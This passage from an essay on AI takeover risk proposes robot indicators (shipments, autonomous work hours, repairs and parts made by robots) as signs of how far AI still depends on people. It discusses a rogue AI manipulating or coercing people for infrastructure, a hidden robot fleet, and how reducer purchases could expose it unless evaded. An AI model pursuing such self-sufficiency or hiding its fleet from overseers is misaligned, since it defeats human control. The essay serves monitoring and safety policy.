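In June 2026, the Metaculus estimate for when commercially available robots will be able to build a personal computer was August 2030. Assembling a computer resembles some of a data-centre technician's work, but standard parts make it much easier than most repairs.

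Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* is another question meant to track the effect of robots on jobs. It compares future US employment in these occupations with 2025. A recession could also reduce employment, so a fall would be hard to attribute to robots. Most of these questions have at most a few dozen forecasters, so small changes in their estimates probably mean little.

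### Measuring work done without help

The robotics industry has mostly judged its progress by machines shipped, tasks demonstrated and hours logged, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. In October 2026, AgiBot (2026) proposed a measure of useful work called Worken:

Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × output efficiency ratio

Only robots working in the real world count as active, and only the time they work by themselves counts as autonomous. The last factor is their output compared with a benchmark for the task, such as how much a person would do.

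The wheel-bearing factory described earlier shows how much difference this makes. Its 15 humanoids worked about 67 hours each, or 1,000 hours in total, and handled 60,000 parts. A skilled worker who took 15 seconds per part would need 250 hours, so the efficiency ratio is about 0.25. If the robots worked by themselves all that time, then

15 × 67 × 0.25 ≈ 250 hours

which is about six weeks of work for one person. A count of deployed robots would have recorded 15.

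Worken can still mislead because it also covers commercial services. Yesky's *智元创新日发布Worken，具身智能开始从“能干活”走向“算产出”* (2026) reports that nearly 500 AgiBot robots work regularly at a Chimelong theme park. If AgiBot rated each robot as productive as a human greeter, together they would match the bearing factory's total in half an hour. Anyone using Worken as a warning sign would have to count industrial work separately. Yesky adds that Worken is still one company's proposal, not an industry standard.

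The formula also leaves out the people who keep the robots working. A factory could report thousands of autonomous hours while technicians spent every night fixing its robots. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* suggests tracking how often people step in, how much maintenance the robots need, how much of the time they are used, and whether customers renew their contracts. Renewals are especially informative because customers who renew already know what the robots cost to maintain.

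Expansion at a single site gives similar evidence. Leikeji reported that Longcheer, the tablet maker, planned to go from four AgiBot robots to 100 in the third quarter of 2026 and eventually to nearly 1,000. If it does, that will be better evidence that the robots are useful than another 1,000 shipments to unnamed buyers.

### Comparing the indicators

The indicators below run roughly from those that would change earliest to those that would change last.

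| Indicator | What it measures | Who publishes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid shipments | Robots delivered | Market research firms and the IFR | Includes robots for research and shows |
| Quality of hands | How many manual jobs robots could do | The hands' makers | Makers test differently, and good hands may wear out quickly |
| Working hours without human help | Useful work done | AgiBot proposes a measure, but nobody publishes an industry total | Easy jobs inflate it, and it leaves out setup and repair |
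| Automation of fabs and power plants | How far the sites AI depends on can run without people | Companies and occasional industry surveys | Automated production can hide manual maintenance |
| Repairs done by robots | Whether robots can keep machines running | Apparently nobody | A robot may swap a part that a person then has to rebuild |
| Robot parts made without people | How close robots are to reproducing | Apparently nobody | A total of 99% is worth little if the missing part is essential |
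| People AI still needs | Dependence on people | Apparently nobody | It can rise as the AI population grows |

Repair is probably the best of these. Every site needs it, it is harder to automate than production, and a fleet can't last without it. The share of repairs that robots do should also rise gradually, so the trend would be visible long before it reaches 100%. Companies could measure it by noting in their maintenance records whether a person or a robot did each job. They should weight each repair by how long it would take a technician, so that a quick battery swap doesn't count as much as a difficult gearbox replacement.

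### The sign may come too late

An AI could take over while people still ran its power plants, without robot statistics giving any warning. It could also become self-sufficient in secret. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that AIs might manipulate or coerce people into providing the infrastructure they need, as a rogue AI does in the scenario AI 2027.

However, a robot fleet would be hard to hide from the companies that sell its parts. At six planetary reducers per robot, 100,000 humanoids would need 600,000 reducers, a fifth of what the world makes in a year. Reducer sales could therefore reveal robots missing from the shipment figures, unless the AI used simpler gears or had its own reducer factory.

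Cotra also suggests that people could get earlier warnings by watching for AIs that try to become more self-sufficient, as an AI attempting a takeover probably would. Investigators might look for AI agents that buy robots, spare parts or power equipment for no clear business reason. Such purchases would be a sign of what an AI was trying to do, which robot totals can't provide.

Robot numbers are mainly useful for showing how much AI still depends on people, and so how much bargaining power people would have if they had already lost political control. They are not a reliable warning of a takeover.

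### Better software could make old robots useful

A more technical objection is that better software could sharply increase the number of useful robots without anyone building more. Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog show how fast such software can improve. In August 2025, two teams of employees who weren't robotics experts tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. It finished four of them in under ten minutes. The team that used an earlier Claude had taken three hours, and the team without AI six.

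The earlier model couldn't do the tasks by itself, and Anthropic hadn't made a special effort to improve Claude's robotics. But Claude still couldn't reliably get the robot dog to bring the ball back, so the largest gains were in setting it up rather than in delicate control.

Software can also make up for missing sensors. Benjie Holson, whose list of robot challenges Brooks cited, told Scientific American that he had expected robots to need a sense of force to insert a key, but that more demonstrations were enough.

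However, software can only control robots that have been built. Makers will probably have built roughly 70,000 humanoids by the end of 2026. If an update made all of them as good as the fast robots in the fleet estimate, they would be only 2.5% of the 2.8 million that might be needed, or 0.4% of the 16 million that might be needed if they performed like the slow robots. Factories also have 5 million industrial robots, but most can't leave their workstations to fix a pump.

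Shipment totals are therefore more useful for estimating the most that sudden progress could achieve than for measuring the work robots do now. A robot that dances in a shopping centre should count towards that estimate, as long as its body could do other work. The objection will also get stronger as the total grows, because if the world had three million humanoids that needed only better software, one update might provide the whole fast fleet overnight.

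### Some dangers need few robots or none

The earlier comparison of ways around a robot shortage showed that an AI could do terrible damage without a large number of robots. Even where it needed robots, a few might be enough. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* points out that machines able to attack world leaders or run biological laboratories on their own might already be catastrophic. A few dozen robots in such a laboratory would not stand out in a world total in the millions.

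This is a good reason to monitor automated laboratories and military robots separately. Robot numbers can still be used to judge whether AI could survive or grow without people, which is all they are suited for.

### Ordinary automation would cause false alarms

Companies will buy robots to save money whether or not any AI is dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rogue AI will try to become self-sufficient in the next decade. Suppose also that robot numbers would cross the alarm level in every such case, and in half of all the harmless ones. Once the alarm went off, the chance of danger would be

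0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 9.5%

The alarm would almost double the estimated risk, but it would still be false more than nine times out of ten. These numbers are invented, but any indicator that rises with ordinary economic growth will have the same problem.

A 9.5% risk would still justify cheap precautions, such as inspecting sites and checking that people can switch robots off, but not closing the factories. Tracking repair and parts production should cause fewer false alarms than tracking shipments, since companies have less reason to remove their last technician than to start buying robots. Tracking therefore seems worthwhile if the early responses are cheap and nobody treats the numbers as proof of a rogue AI.

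The measurements could also become less reliable once people acted on them. Robot makers now have a reason to exaggerate how independent their machines are, because it attracts customers, but they would have a reason to understate it if independence brought inspections. Inspectors would need access to maintenance records instead of relying on company announcements.

### Who tracks robots now

No safety framework, government body or independent evaluator appears to track robots as a sign that AI could do without people. In April, *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* described this kind of work as almost entirely absent, and Multiplier invited people to apply for funding to do it.

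Anthropic tests its models for several dangerous abilities before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company's August 2026 risk report covered the same three areas, which don't include robotics.

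Embody, a set of robot tests from Anthropic, may be the nearest thing to safety monitoring. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models control simulated robots in several ways, such as setting the force of each motor, writing control programs and supervising a trained robot model. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, scores rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

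The results depended heavily on the tools the models had. When the models controlled a robot arm directly, they completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks. On a smaller set of tasks, a cursor that gave the distance to any point in the camera image raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. No model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model alone will understate what it can do with a trained controller, which any company deploying it would probably supply.

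Embody measures how well AI controls robots, but doesn't cover how many robots there are, how long they last or who repairs them. Such tests also go out of date quickly. Playground's ratings show that language models became much better at controlling robots between September and November 2026, after Anthropic published its results in July.

Annual reports have the same weakness. Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that Stanford's AI Index found robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Five months later, Figure reported 56% success in unfamiliar homes. The tasks differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a warning system would need updates more than once a year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also publishes indicators of AI's abilities, but these don't show how many workers machines have replaced.

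A proper tracker could combine existing work. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed robots' reliability, speed, cost and ability to adapt on specific tasks, because a task that looks solved in a demonstration may fail in practice. SemiAnalysis' *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* sorts robots into levels that start with scripted motion. Delicate work that depends on force, such as starting a screw on the correct thread, was still at the research stage in 2025. A tracker could use these levels to separate hours spent on hard jobs from hours on easy ones.

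### A reading for late 2026

The next table gives the latest value of each indicator and a change that should prompt action. The thresholds are judgements, and most are meant to leave a few years for a response.

| Indicator | Late 2026 | Change that should prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid shipments | About 70,000 built so far, perhaps 10,000 of them for factories and warehouses | 100,000 in regular industrial work, or 1 million of any kind |
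| Quality of hands | Up to 22 driven joints, but touch sensors can fail within a few thousand grasps | A hand whose sense of touch lasts a million grasps |
| Working hours without human help | About 80 hours per failure in the best public trial, at fixed workstations | 1,000 hours per failure at several sites with varied work |
| Automation of fabs and power plants | Mostly manual maintenance; fab staff expect to automate scheduled upkeep around 2033 | The expected date moves to before 2030, or a fab runs for a month with nobody inside |
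| Repairs done by robots | No figure, probably close to zero | 10% of repair work at any large industrial site |
| Robot parts made without people | No figure, probably close to zero for the whole supply chain | A reducer or motor factory runs for a month with nobody inside |
| People AI still needs | Roughly 5 to 25 million | Fewer than 1 million |

A fleet that needs help only once every 1,000 hours could keep itself going fairly easily, even if it worked slowly. If robots' share of repairs doubled every year, they would reach the 10% threshold only a little over three years before they were doing all the repairs.

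None of the indicators with a published value is close to its threshold, but the robot count could reach its own fairly soon. If the total number of humanoids doubled every seven months, it would reach 1 million in early 2029. At that rate, the number in factories and warehouses would reach 100,000 in late 2028 if all 10,000 there now were in regular use. Most are still in trials, so the real date would probably be later.

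The response should depend on which threshold the robots cross. If 100,000 robots were in regular industrial work, governments could require makers to report where their robots work, what they do and who can control them remotely. The American communications regulator already decides which new foreign humanoids may enter the country, so it could ask for some of this information now.

If robots began to do much of the repair work at power plants and fabs, the owners should keep enough trained staff to run these sites without robots, and practise doing so. This would cost money, because the staff would often have little to do. But it would preserve some of AI's dependence on people, and a company could shut down a misbehaving robot fleet while keeping the plant running.

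If a parts factory ran without people, or AI needed fewer than a million people, AI companies should stop relying on AI's need for people to restrain their models. They would need other safeguards, which are still weak for robots. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* argues that very few techniques exist for understanding or controlling robot foundation models. Berman and colleagues want better ways to let an AI handle some objects while blocking its access to others.

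The most urgent step is to collect the missing figures. A government could start by asking a dozen fabs, power plants and robot factories how many hours people and robots each spent on repairs last year. If it repeated the survey every six months, it would have about four sets of results by late 2028.
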